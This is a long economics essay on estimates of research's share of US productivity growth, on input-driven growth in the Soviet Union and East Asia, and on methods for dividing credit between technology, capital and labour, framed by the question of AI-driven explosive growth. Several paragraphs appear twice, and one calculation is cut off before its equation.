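Anthropic has also tested research judgement. In April 2026 its Claude Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. This shows how much OpenAI values AI's help, but it measures an input to research rather than its results. With a fixed stock of chips, using more computing to run coding models would leave less for experiments or training.

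In November 2026 Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in its models' abilities, as Mathur (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. According to Xataka, Kavukcuoglu also credited self-improvement with more frequent releases, but he did not explain how the company uses it and said there had been no big sudden change. Much of the gain came from investments made six or seven months earlier. Google had fallen behind Anthropic and OpenAI, so part of the leap may have been catching up.

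*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows in a simple model that feedback from AI self-improvement can become self-amplifying before progress visibly accelerates, and that progress can be rapid without self-amplifying feedback. Neither a leap in ability nor steady progress is therefore enough to establish whether the feedback can sustain itself.

These companies were also adding chips quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity has been doubling about every seven months. So even if software research had clearly accelerated at one of these companies, that would not show it could have done so without the added chips.

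## How much of past growth came from research

Erdil and Barnett use national accounts to estimate that formal research produced only about 20 per cent of the growth in US labour productivity, or output per hour, between 1988 and 2022. This estimate supports much of their case for broad automation. National accounts go back much further than AI companies' figures, which cover only a few years and can't be used to separate the effect of better software from that of more chips.

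### How Erdil and Barnett reach 20 per cent

Labour productivity grew by about 1.9 per cent a year over that period and TFP by about 0.8. Epoch AI's essay starts with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' estimate that research paid for by private firms added 0.2 points a year. It then takes from Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens the finding that government research produced about a quarter of TFP growth, which is another 0.2:

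$$\frac{0.2 + 0.2}{1.9} \approx 0.21$$

The same 0.4 points are half of TFP growth. Erdil and Barnett attribute much of the other half to better management, learning by doing and the spread of existing knowledge.

The official figures have changed little since. The table gives the breakdown for private business outside farming from 1987 to 2024, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026).

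| Source of growth in output per hour | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More capital per hour, other than research | 0.8 |
| Firms' own research, counted as capital | 0.1 |
| A more skilled and experienced workforce | 0.3 |
| Benefits of private research to other firms | 0.2 |
| The rest of TFP | 0.7 |
| Total (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding) | 2.0 |

The Bureau calculates the 0.2 from research spending and an assumed return, rather than estimating research's effect from productivity data. It adds up firms' past research spending, subtracts an allowance for outdated knowledge, and assumes that each extra dollar in this stock raises other firms' output by 30 cents a year. In 2019, for example, the stock grew by about $71 billion, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contribution (1987-2019) and Stocks (1963-2019) of Research and Development (R&D)*. Thirty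 per cent of that is $21 billion, or 0.15 per cent of the sector's output. An assumed return of 60 per cent would have doubled the contribution.

The 30 per cent figure is reasonable. Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen estimated in 2013 that private research returns about 55 per cent a year to the economy as a whole. Firms typically earn 20 to 30 per cent on their own research, which leaves 25 to 35 per cent for everyone else.

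American firms use ideas from Germany, Japan and increasingly China, and the benefit appears in the unexplained part of TFP in the official figures. Erdil and Barnett's number is therefore an estimate of American research's contribution to American growth. An estimate for the world economy should count all of the world's research.

Official statistics also miss much domestic innovation. Jones points out that the American count of researchers covers only science and engineering work that needs the equivalent of a four-year degree. It probably left out the young Steve Jobs and Bill Gates, as well as people who invent new fruit drinks. Including such work would raise the share of growth attributed to deliberate invention. It would also make "research" broader and harder to automate from inside a data centre.

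Another approach is to ask what research returns to society as a whole. Benjamin Jones (a different economist from Charles Jones) and Lawrence Summers made a simple calculation in 2022. Suppose the United States stopped all research for one year and lost that year's growth in income per person, about 1.8 per cent, for ever. It would save about 2.7 per cent of GDP in research spending. The annual return on the spending is then

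The bigger problem is that the 0.2 covers only spillovers to other firms and leaves out what a firm earns from its own research. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contribution of Research and Development (R&D) to Private Nonfarm Business Sector* advises counting both parts to get the total effect. *Contribution of Research and Development (R&D) Intensity to Labor Productivity*, a series in the St Louis Federal Reserve's FRED database, implies that the missing part contributed about 0.12 points a year between 1987 and 2022. Adding it raises research's share from 21 to about 27 per cent. Since 2019 this part has grown to about 0.24 points a year.

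The omission also undermines a check that Erdil and Barnett offer. Capital deepening contributed about five times as much to growth as private research did, and US spending on the two is in about the same ratio, $5 trillion a year to $1 trillion. They take the match as a sign that the estimate is about right. But firms decide how much to invest by what they expect to earn themselves, and the 0.2 measures the gains that go to others. The comparable figure is the 0.1 in the table, which makes the ratio about eight to one.

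### Government research

Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, tried to measure the causal effect of public research on productivity directly. They went through the postwar budgets of five federal agencies, including NASA and the Department of Defense, and picked out large changes in research funding that were not responses to the state of the economy. They then followed productivity for up to 15 years after each change.

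Extra funding for civilian research raised TFP slowly, with the clearest effects after 8 to 15 years. A 1 per cent increase in the government's stock of research eventually raised business TFP by about 0.2 per cent. Some of that came from schools, roads and other infrastructure that state and local governments built in the same years. Excluding their contribution, the effect was about 0.11 per cent. Even this lower estimate implies that each dollar added to the stock of civilian research raises output by $1.40 to $2.10 a year, which is a very high return.

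Erdil and Barnett's "quarter of TFP growth" comes from the first version of Fieldhouse and Mertens's paper, and ITIF (2023), a US think tank, reported the same figure. The December 2025 version lowers it to a fifth. The revision hardly affects the 20 per cent, because Fieldhouse and Mertens put the contribution of public research since 1990 at 0.19 points a year. The fraction is an average for the whole postwar period, and public research contributed more in the early decades. Between 1947 and 1969 it accounted for nearly half a point of annual TFP growth of almost 2 per cent.

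The estimate is less secure than the small revision suggests. It relies heavily on the space race, and the effect is only marginally significant if the late 1950s and early 1960s are excluded. It also assumes that military research added nothing to productivity. The data on military research are so noisy that Fieldhouse and Mertens could not tell whether its effect was positive or negative. But military funding supported the early development of computers and the internet, so zero is probably too low.

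The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical Note on Public R&D and Productivity Growth* (2012) assumes a spillover return of 10 per cent on public research, far below Fieldhouse and Mertens' preferred figure of 171 per cent. The Bureau chose a low figure because much government and university research has no commercial aim and it found only one study close enough to its purpose to be useful. If the true return were 10 per cent, Fieldhouse and Mertens' 0.19 points would shrink to about 0.01, and Erdil and Barnett's total would fall from 21 per cent to about 11. Fieldhouse and Mertens have the better evidence, since they look at what happened after funding changed. But a range this wide makes the public half of the 20 per cent much less certain than the private half.

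### Accounts that give research more credit

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* credits research with all TFP growth. Doing the same with Erdil and Barnett's figures would raise research's share of labour productivity growth from 21 to 42 per cent.

*Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones, 2002) credits research with a larger share of growth, partly because it includes foreign research. The number of scientists and engineers doing research in the United States, Japan, West Germany, France and Britain grew by 4.8 per cent a year between 1950 and 1993. Jones assumes that the five countries share one stock of ideas, so an idea found in any of them is immediately available to the others. American output per hour grew by 2 per cent a year. Jones credits 49 per cent of this growth to the rising share of workers doing research, 16 per cent to the growing labour force from which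 researchers came, and 32 per cent to education. Research in the five countries therefore gets 65 per cent of the credit.

But Jones assumed that 1 per cent more researchers would raise productivity by 0.27 per cent. He chose this value to make the parts of his breakdown add up to total growth, rather than measuring it. His separate statistical estimates ranged from 0.05 to 0.33. At 0.05, research would explain only 12 per cent of growth, and more than half of growth would be unexplained. At 0.33, research would explain 80 per cent, and the parts would add up to more than actual growth. Erdil and Barnett's 20 per cent is between those two shares.

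In a later review, Jones attributes more of growth to other causes. Income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1950. Jones attributes 0.5 percentage points of this to education, 0.2 to the rise in the share of people with jobs, 0.3 to the better allocation of talent and the remaining 1.0 to new ideas, so research gets half the credit. Jones calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The 1.0 also includes anything else that raised productivity, such as better management.

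Part of the gap between half and 20 per cent comes from the treatment of capital, because Jones credits investment that merely keeps pace with output to whatever made output grow. The rest comes from what counts as research and whose research it is:

| Account | Research's share of growth | Spillovers to other firms | Foreign research | Innovation outside formal research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Barnett | About 20% | Assumed for private research, estimated for public | Left out | Left out |
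| Jones, 2002 | 65% | Included in full | Included for four other rich countries | Credited to the researchers in official counts |
| Jones's later review | 50% | Included in full | Included | Included with ideas |

The estimate depends heavily on how foreign research is treated. American firms use ideas from Germany, Japan and increasingly China, and the official figures include the benefit in the unexplained part of TFP. Erdil and Barnett's number is therefore an estimate of what American research contributed to American growth. An estimate for the world economy should count all of the world's research.

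Official statistics also miss much domestic innovation. Jones points out that the American count of researchers covers only science and engineering work that needs the equivalent of a four-year degree. It probably left out the young Steve Jobs and Bill Gates, and people who invent new kinds of fruit drink. Including such work would raise the share of growth attributed to deliberate invention. It would also make "research" a broader category that is harder to automate from inside a data centre.

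Another approach is to ask what research returns to society as a whole. Benjamin Jones (a different economist from Charles Jones) and Lawrence Summers made a simple calculation in 2022. Suppose the United States stopped all research for one year and permanently lost that year's growth in income per person, about 1.8 per cent. It would save about 2.7 per cent of GDP in research spending. The annual return on the spending is then

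$$\frac{1.8}{2.7} \approx 67\%$$

Fieldhouse and Mertens (2025), in *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, compared this with the other estimates. They averaged returns of 55 per cent on private research and 171 per cent on civilian public research with the return on military research, weighting each by its share of spending. The average is 67 per cent if military research returns about 10 per cent, which is plausible because that work is often secret and mostly aimed at developing weapons.

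The 67 per cent return is based on the assumption that research produced all growth, so it can't be used to work out how much growth came from research. If research produced only 20 per cent of growth, the same calculation would give a return of 13 per cent. That is less than firms typically earn on their own research, even without counting the benefits to others, so at first sight the 20 per cent looks much too low.

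Obsolescence explains at least part of the conflict. The Bureau's method counts only the net addition to the stock of knowledge, which was $71 billion in 2019. Firms spent several times that on research that year, but most of the spending replaced knowledge that the Bureau assumes had gone out of date. If all research had stopped, the stock would have shrunk, and growth would eventually have fallen by much more than the 0.2 points a year that the method attributes to research.

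Erdil and Besiroglu's growth model uses returns to research of 0.32, which it gets by crediting research with all TFP growth. If research produced only half of that growth, as Erdil and Barnett estimate, the figure should be nearer 0.16. Growth would then stop accelerating if the returns to physical inputs fell below 0.84, instead of 0.68. Learning by doing could make up the difference, since it also increases with the size of the economy, but then it would deserve some of the credit that the model gives to research.

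### Economies that grew mainly by adding inputs

Some countries have expanded their capital or workforce much faster than their productivity, which gives a rough test of whether growth from one factor runs out. The Soviet Union is the best-known case. *The Soviet Economic Decline* (Easterly and Fischer, 1995) compares the growth of its output and capital over several decades. The table shows percentage growth per year.

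| Period | Output per worker | Capital per worker | TFP, if capital's elasticity is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 5.8 | 7.4 | 2.8 |
| 1960s | 3.0 | 5.4 | 0.8 |
| 1970s | 2.1 | 5.0 | 0.1 |
| 1980–87 | 1.4 | 4.0 | −0.2 |

By the 1980s, capital per worker was growing nearly three times as fast as output per worker. The last column suggests that TFP growth had stopped, but it assumes an elasticity of substitution of one. Easterly and Fischer found that an elasticity of about 0.4 fitted the data better. With that elasticity, TFP growth stayed roughly constant, and output growth slowed because each additional machine per worker added less and less output. Under either assumption, heavy investment did not keep growth going.

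A lack of scientists is an unlikely explanation, because the Soviet Union had one of the largest research workforces in the world. Many of these researchers worked for the military, and factory managers had little reason to adopt new methods. The Soviet case therefore counts against relying on either research or capital alone.

East Asia grew faster and for longer. *The Tyranny of Numbers* (Alwyn Young, 1995) splits the growth of four economies there into its sources. The figures are again percentages or percentage points a year, and labour includes the effect of better education. The figures for South Korea and Taiwan exclude farming.

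| Economy | Output growth | From capital | From labour | From TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, 1966–91 | 7.3 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Singapore, 1966–90 | 8.7 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| South Korea, 1966–90 | 10.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| Taiwan, 1966–90 | 9.4 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 2.6 |

Paul Krugman had used Young's early results in a 1994 essay, *The Myth of Asia's Miracle*, to compare Singapore with the Soviet Union. The share of Singapore's population with jobs had risen from 27 to 51 per cent, and investment from 11 to more than 40 per cent of output. Neither share could double again, so Krugman expected growth to slow.

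Chang-Tai Hsieh (2002) disputed the figures for Singapore. If the country had accumulated capital without improving its technology, each new machine should have earned less than the last, but investors' returns had stayed about the same. Hsieh estimated TFP growth from wages and returns instead of quantities of inputs. His estimates were more than 2 percentage points a year higher than Young's for Singapore and about 1 point higher for Taiwan. For South Korea and Hong Kong, the two methods gave roughly the same results. Singapore also kept growing after 1990 and is now richer per person than the United States, which no one would have expected from the Soviet comparison.

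China's growth since 1980 came more evenly from capital and productivity. In *Understanding China's Growth* (2012), Xiaodong Zhu found that income per person grew by about 8 per cent a year between 1978 and 2007. Growth in capital accounted for roughly half of this, TFP growth for about 3 percentage points, and increases in schooling and employment for most of the rest. Between 1952 and 1978, TFP had fallen by about 1 per cent a year. Research contributed little to the turnaround. TFP rose mainly because farmers gained the right to sell part of their harvest, workers moved from farms to factories, and private firms took over much of what state firms had done.

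Young (2003) thought official statistics had understated Chinese inflation and so overstated growth, and estimated that TFP outside farming grew only 1.4 per cent a year up to 1998. After the 2008 financial crisis, China kept investing more than 40 per cent of its output, but output growth slowed, and Loren Brandt and colleagues (2020) estimate that TFP growth fell from 2.8 per cent a year to 0.7.

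These cases support a weaker claim than Erdil's. Adding capital brought diminishing returns when the workforce could not grow with it, most clearly in the Soviet Union. But on Young's figures, Singapore grew by almost 9 per cent a year for 24 years with hardly any TFP growth, because it could add workers and schooling along with machines. An economy that could manufacture AI workers would not face the limit Krugman pointed to. None of the cases tests whether better technology alone could bring fast growth, since no country has had rapid TFP growth while its capital and workforce stayed constant.

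### Catching up and moving the frontier

All of these countries were also catching up with richer ones, so they could import machines and copy methods invented elsewhere. Jones points out that nobody thinks Singapore or Luxembourg grows only because of its own researchers' ideas. A country that is catching up can raise TFP quickly with little research of its own. The world's most advanced economies have to invent the next technology, which is slower, and their growth per person has stayed near 2 per cent a year for 150 years.

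Catch-up growth is therefore weak evidence about what research contributes, but it is useful evidence about how fast an economy can put existing technology to work. If automated research produced decades' worth of designs in a few years, the rest of the economy would resemble South Korea in 1966, with the technology already invented and most of the factories still to build. The fastest catch-up economies grew by about 10 per cent a year, a third of the explosive rate. An automated economy could grow faster, because it would not have to train and house human workers as they did. Still, their experience suggests that a sudden increase in inventions would take time to raise output.

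### The AI economy so far

The AI boom has so far added more to spending than to productivity. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom. He found that building data centres had raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent by the third quarter of 2026. The accompanying boom in share prices raised the total to 0.6 per cent by encouraging people to spend more.

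The effect is small because most of the equipment comes from abroad. Spending on data centres, computers and communications equipment had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3 per cent of GDP, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imports. GDP counts only what a country produces itself, so the imported part adds to the GDP of the countries that make the chips and servers. If the spending continued at 1.6 per cent of GDP, the level it was due to reach by the end of 2026, GDP would be about 0.45 per cent higher by late 2028.

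Furman's estimate covers only demand, so it leaves out any productivity gains from AI. Furman sees some signs of such gains but calls them "debatable and not large". *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve economists, reaches a similar view. It attributes most of the recent pickup in productivity growth to causes that predate generative AI, and reports that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

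Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford is more optimistic. According to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*, he estimated that US productivity grew by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, nearly twice the average of the past decade, and argued that firms were starting to benefit from years of reorganising around AI. In March 2026, however, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in private business outside farming grew by 2.2 per cent in 2025, down from 3.0 per cent the year before, while TFP growth fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent. One year's figures are too noisy to rule out an effect from AI, but they don't show productivity growth speeding up.

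The rest of the economy has not expanded along with the data centres. Furman notes that private investment outside data centres, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8 per cent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 per cent. Spending on factory construction fell by 22 per cent in a year. Because few workers are idle and inflation is above the Federal Reserve's target, extra demand tends to push up interest rates, which discourages other building. AI could ease that constraint only by doing enough work to make labour less scarce.

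## How to divide credit between research, capital and labour

Economists looking at the same growth can give research very different shares of the credit, partly because they mean different things by credit. When inputs multiply one another, there are several reasonable ways to divide the credit, depending on the question. In the interview with Patel, Erdil asked "how do you do the credit attribution?" and proposed ranking inputs by their output elasticities.

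The table applies the main methods to the tenfold example, in which TFP triples, capital and labour each rise tenfold, and output rises thirtyfold. It shows the share of the growth that each method assigns to each factor. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Method | TFP | Capital | Labour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth accounting in logarithms | 32% | 27% | 41% | 100% |
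| Adding one factor alone | 7% | 5% | 10% | 22% |
| Removing one factor | 69% | 62% | 77% | 209% |
| Shapley value | 33% | 29% | 39% | 100% |
| Capital-output ratio | 54% | −22% | 68% | 100% |

### Growth accounting in logarithms

Standard growth accounting uses logarithms because they turn multiplication into addition:

$$\ln 30 = \ln 3 + 0.4\ln 10 + 0.6\ln 10$$

The left side is 3.40, and the terms on the right are 1.10, 0.92 and 1.38, or 32, 27 and 41 per cent of the total. These shares show how much of the growth came with the increase in each factor, but not why the factors increased. *Notes on Growth Accounting* (Barro, 1998) describes the exercise as a preliminary step towards analysing the fundamental causes of growth. If the extra workers in the example are AI systems, labour gets 41 per cent of the credit even though those workers would not exist without AI research.

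TFP's share isn't research's share either, because TFP has other sources and part of research's effect appears under capital and labour. Hulten (2001) points out in *Total Factor Productivity* that if research were worth no more to society than to the firms that pay for it, its whole effect would appear under capital and labour. A study he cites of the American electrical machinery industry between 1960 and 1980 attributed 35 per cent of TFP growth to technical innovation and 42 per cent to economies of scale. If research produced half of the TFP growth in the example, it would get 16 per cent of the credit for the growth in output.

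The method can also mislead when elasticities change along the way. In *Growth Accounting*, Hulten (2009) explains that economists infer the elasticities from the prices firms paid, so the results hold only for the path the economy actually took. Suppose capital and labour both rise tenfold, TFP stays fixed, and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. Output rises tenfold whichever comes first. But if all the machines arrive before the workers, most of them stand idle at first, and capital gets only 19 per cent of the credit, compared with 66 per cent if the workers arrive first.

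### Adding or removing one factor

Besiroglu's distinction between necessary and sufficient factors suggests two simpler tests. One is to increase a single factor and leave the others at their original levels. If output starts at 1, tripling TFP alone raises it by 2, which is 7 per cent of the full rise of 29. Increasing capital alone gives 5 per cent and increasing labour alone gives 10 per cent, so no factor is close to sufficient by itself.

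Those low shares partly reflect the size of the changes. If each factor had grown by only 1 per cent, the separate gains would have summed to more than 99 per cent of the joint gain. The test is therefore useful for huge expansions but adds little to growth accounting for an ordinary year.

The other test is to take one factor's increase away from the final economy. Without better technology, output would have risen tenfold instead of thirtyfold. That cuts the increase from 29 times initial output to 9, or by 69 per cent. Removing the extra capital cuts it by 62 per cent, and removing the extra labour by 77 per cent. These cuts add up to more than 100 per cent because the same output can depend on several factors at once. The 69 per cent figure for technology therefore doesn't mean that capital and labour deserve only 31 per cent of the credit.

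Jones and Tonetti used a removal test to find that American business would have lost 87 per cent of its TFP growth if automation had stopped spreading in 1950. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5 instead of 0.3, the loss is 134 per cent, which means TFP would have fallen. Automation contributed nothing under another definition, which counts only the moment when a firm switches from a worker to a machine.

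Jones and Tonetti compare this with asking how much growth comes from new companies. New companies account for nearly all growth if everything Apple and Google have ever done counts, but for very little if only their first year counts. The starting date also matters for automated research. Removing automated research from 2026 onwards would give it credit for decades of later improvements, while removing it only in 2040 would give it much less.

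Removal tests also require a guess about what people would have done instead. Jones and Tonetti assume machines would have kept improving at their historical pace, but acknowledge that researchers would presumably have changed direction if firms could not automate new tasks. Likewise, without AI researchers, companies would probably hire more human ones.

### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing the proceeds of cooperation, always produces shares that add up to 100 per cent. The economist adds the factors one at a time, records how much output each adds on arrival, and averages the results over every possible order. Three factors can arrive in six orders. TFP adds 2 if it comes first, 5 if it follows capital alone, 8 if it follows labour alone and 20 if it comes last:

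$$\frac{2 + 2 + 5 + 8 + 20 + 20}{6} = 9.5$$

That is 33 per cent of 29. Capital gets 29 per cent and labour 39, much the same as in growth accounting.

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing credit fairly, not an estimate of what caused the growth. It gives equal weight to every order in which the factors could arrive, including impossible ones, such as AI workers arriving before the technology that makes them possible. Leaving out the impossible orders lowers the share credited to technology (TFP) to 10 per cent, because a factor that arrives early has less to multiply.

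The answer also depends on how the economist groups the factors. Erdil and those who put research first disagree mainly over how much credit belongs to technology and how much to the scale of the economy. If capital and labour count as a single factor, TFP adds 2 when it comes first and 20 when it comes last. The average is 11, which raises TFP's share of the credit from 33 to 38 per cent.

In all these methods except the restricted version of the Shapley value, labour is most important, followed by technology and then capital. That order comes from the assumed increases, which multiply output by 4 for labour, 3 for technology and 2.5 for capital. If TFP had risen fivefold, technology would have come first.

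### Crediting technology with the capital it induces

So far, capital has received credit as though it grew independently of technology. Suppose technology makes labour 6 per cent more productive each year, capital per worker keeps pace, and capital's share of income is a third. Growth accounting credits capital with 2 percentage points of the growth in output per worker and TFP with the other 4. Hulten's 2001 survey argues that technology deserves credit for all 6, because capital grew only in response to it.

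To make this correction, economists replace the amount of capital with the ratio of capital to output. The textbook production function then becomes

$$Y = A^{1/0.6}\left(\frac{K}{Y}\right)^{0.4/0.6}L$$

Capital now gets credit only for growing faster than output. In the example, tripling $A$ multiplies output by 6.2, and ten times as much labour multiplies it by 10. Together they would have raised output 62-fold if capital had kept pace with output. But capital rose only tenfold while output rose thirtyfold, so the ratio of capital to output fell by two-thirds, which multiplies output by 0.48. In logarithms, TFP gets 54 per cent of the credit, labour 68 and capital minus 22. Capital's figure is negative because capital grew less than it normally would have, given the improvement in technology and the larger workforce, not because machines reduced output.

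The same correction raises research's share in the American figures from about 20 to about 35 per cent, because dividing Erdil and Barnett's 0.4 points for research by 0.6 gives 0.67 points out of 1.9. Hulten applied a similar correction to US output growth between 1948 and 1966, which raised technology's share from 34 to 64 per cent. For Hong Kong, South Korea and Taiwan between 1966 and about 1990, the correction raised technology's share from about a third to nearly half, which weakens the claim that those countries grew mainly by adding inputs.

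This method applies to the long run, since capital takes years to adjust. It credits technology for the machines that a richer economy buys, but does not credit machines and workers for the research that a richer economy pays for. The opposite convention is equally possible, since with returns to research of 0.32 the larger economy could pay for all the research behind the tripling of TFP. Under that convention, technology gets no independent credit, capital gets 40 per cent and labour gets 60 per cent.

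Both conventions fit the same growth path, so an economist has to know what started the growth to choose between them. A discovery that made AI workers possible would be a reason to credit research, while a surge of investment in existing designs would be a reason to credit capital.

The capital-output method's problems get worse as investment can supply more of the inputs. Suppose TFP grows by 0.8 per cent a year, inputs that cannot be manufactured grow by 1 per cent, and all other (reproducible) inputs grow as fast as output. The table shows how the results change as the reproducible inputs' combined output elasticity rises.

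| Elasticity of reproducible inputs | Output growth per year | Technology's share of the credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.3% | 57% |
| 0.8 | 5% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 17% | 94% |
| 0.99 | 81% | 99% |
| 1 | No steady rate | Undefined |

Technology gets nearly all the credit in the fourth row, although it improves no faster than in the first. The last row is Trammell and Korinek's case of fully automated production, and the economy of 100 machines that grew by 35 per cent a year is an example. Its technology never improved, so technology deserves no credit. The method gives capital none either, because the ratio of capital to output never changed. All the growth is therefore left unexplained, whereas ordinary growth accounting would attribute 100 per cent of it to capital.

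If technology improves in such an economy, the growth rate rises permanently, and the extra machines that result from one improvement keep multiplying. The contribution credited to that improvement therefore depends on how many years the economist counts.

### Where an extra dollar or an extra AI worker does most good

Erdil told Patel that labour matters more than capital because its output elasticity is about 0.6, compared with about 0.3 for capital. Epoch AI's essay implies an elasticity of around 0.12 for research, which puts it behind both.

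An elasticity compares equal percentage increases, but by Erdil and Barnett's figures 1 per cent more labour costs about 20 times as much as 1 per cent more research labour. To compare the effect of an extra dollar, each elasticity has to be divided by spending:

$$\frac{0.12/1}{0.6/20} = 4$$

An extra dollar spent on research labour therefore eventually adds four times as much output as an extra dollar spent on labour in general. The essay also mentions a research elasticity of about 0.3, which follows from crediting research with all TFP growth and raises the ratio to ten. So although research has the lowest elasticity of the three, an extra dollar spent on it adds much more output than one spent on labour. The calculation is rough, because it applies the elasticity for all research spending to researchers' pay alone.

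Businesses keep only part of the benefit of their research, so they don't close this gap. Suppose a firm's last dollar of research and its last dollar of machinery each earn it 25 cents a year. The firm has no reason to move money from one to the other. But if the research also brings other firms 30 cents a year, society would gain if the firm moved money from machinery to research.

For this reason, the five-to-one ratio of American spending on capital to spending on private research can't show where more money would do the most good. Erdil and Barnett use the ratio to check past contributions, but even that requires assuming that returns diminish equally steeply for both kinds of spending and that firms can't easily invest in the other sources of TFP. They accept that spillovers and duplicated research might explain the low spending on research, but they argue that TFP varies between countries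 and periods for too many other reasons for research to explain most of it. That is a reasonable argument about research's total contribution, but it doesn't address the value of an extra dollar.

Another problem is that there might be so many AI workers that comparing small changes would not be useful. For an economy with 160 million ordinary workers and 8 million researchers, the table shows how much output would eventually rise if AI workers could do either job as well as people and capital stayed the same.

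| Extra AI workers | All in ordinary work | All in research (elasticity 0.12) | All in research (elasticity 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.4% | 1.4% | 3.6% |
| 160 million | 52% | 44% | 149% |
| 1.6 billion | 322% | 89% | 391% |

At the lower elasticity, the first million AI workers raise output more in research, but 160 million raise it slightly more in ordinary work. Output would rise most, by 74 per cent, with about 47 million of them in research and the rest in ordinary work. At the higher elasticity, research is the better use of them in every row.

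These figures are based on the assumption that research can absorb any number of workers. Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on a field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the remaining bottlenecks are. An extra AI worker might be very valuable in software design but nearly useless in a field where every laboratory is already full. Trammell's work on parallel research implies another limit.

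A human researcher usually earns more than a shop worker, but the same AI system might cost about as much to run in either job. Human wages would then be a poor guide to where AI workers should go. The cost of the chemicals, instruments and test plants that researchers need would matter more when comparing the two jobs.

### Ranking by contribution to feedback

An elasticity also measures only the direct effect on output, whereas explosive growth depends on what the extra output makes possible later. The economy of machines described earlier grows by 35 per cent a year, consuming 60 per cent of its output and investing the rest. A 10 per cent improvement in making consumer goods raises output by 6 per cent at once, and consumption stays 10 per cent higher than it would have been. A 10 per cent improvement in building machines raises output by only 4 per cent at once, but it also lifts growth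 to 39 per cent a year. After a decade, the economy has a third more machines and a third more consumption than it would otherwise have had.

The machines would rank first by feedback, even though the consumer goods have the larger immediate effect. Davidson and colleagues also rank by feedback when they study AI. In their model, chip research can supply about two-thirds of the feedback despite being a small part of the economy.

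Even the ranking of feedback loops depends on the question. Chip research has the strongest loop in that model, but Forethought considers chip production the most likely to sustain acceleration by itself, and the software loop is the fastest. A strong loop may also start so small that it adds little to output for a long time. Feedback is more useful for judging whether growth will accelerate, while elasticities better show how a small change would affect output now.

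### When GDP is a poor yardstick

All of these methods divide up growth in real GDP, but Trammell (2026) argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that real GDP is a poor guide to which possible future would be most prosperous. The future with the fastest GDP growth would not necessarily be the best one, even though richer countries and more prosperous decades usually have higher GDP.

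The difficulty comes from how statisticians calculate growth. They average the growth rates of all goods, giving more weight to goods people spend more on. This produces a consistent measure of prosperity if everyone has the same tastes and divides a large budget between goods in the same proportions as a small one. Real people don't divide their budgets this way, since the rich spend a smaller share of their income on food than the poor do.

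Trammell imagines an economy that produces only food, with output growing by 5 per cent a year. Someone then invents string quartets, whose supply grows by 1 per cent a year. People are better off, because they have as much food as before and can now also hear music. But as food becomes plentiful, they spend a growing share of their money on music, and GDP growth falls towards 1 per cent. If the quartets later disappeared, measured GDP would be lower than if nobody had ever invented them, even though people would have the same amount of food.

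TFP has the same problem because economists calculate it from output. Suppose a fixed number of researchers can raise productivity by 5 per cent a year if they all work on one good. If they divide their time equally between five goods, and their discoveries about one don't help with the others, productivity grows by 1 per cent a year for each. An economist would conclude that research had become only a fifth as effective. But people might much prefer having five goods, and the researchers would have worked just as hard.

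Research that creates new goods, such as new kinds of music, can therefore get too little credit, or even negative credit, if the aim is to measure how much it improves people's lives. This problem is smaller for research that makes existing goods more plentiful. The bias doesn't affect comparisons of physical scale, such as the claim that technology alone can't produce a Dyson sphere.

Ordinary measurement errors also hide some of research's benefits. Statisticians try to count a better product as more of the old one, but they miss some improvements. Hulten reports a US commission's estimate that these missed improvements made consumer price inflation look 0.6 percentage points a year too high. If the same error applied to all output, and research deserved credit for all the missing growth, Erdil and Barnett's figure would rise from 0.4 points out of 1.9 to 1.0 out of 2.5, or 40 per cent.

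That is a generous estimate, since better management and learning by doing also improve products. Hulten warns against extending such corrections too far back. Applying the 0.6 points back to 1774 would cut the estimate of average American income that year from $765 to an implausible $202, in 1992 dollars.

Better statistics could capture missed quality improvements, but they could not solve the problem with the string quartets. Trammell describes a model in which one good after another becomes unlimited in supply, but people keep moving their spending to newer and scarcer goods, and GDP growth never changes. An economy could therefore change enormously without meeting the 30 per cent definition of explosive growth. Trammell's median forecast is that GDP growth will peak at about ten times its present rate, with very wide uncertainty in both directions.

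Trammell recommends choosing a measure to suit the question. Energy use can track the economy's physical expansion. A measure based on interest rates and the value people place on staying alive can track how well off they are. GDP growth may still be a fair guide to how fast the world seems to be changing.

### A procedure for an AI-driven growth path

An economist who wanted to divide credit for a period of AI-driven growth, whether past or simulated, could proceed as follows.

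1. Choose the outcome and the dates before calculating anything. The outcome might be GDP, energy use or a measure of welfare. The dates should include the research that made the AI possible, or that research will get no credit.

2. Collect yearly data on prices, quantities and spending for old and new goods, and on buildings, robots, power stations, chips and hours of human work. Research needs separate figures for people, AI workers, computing for experiments and equipment, including research done abroad. The economist also needs to know what share of tasks AI does without people in production and in each field of research.

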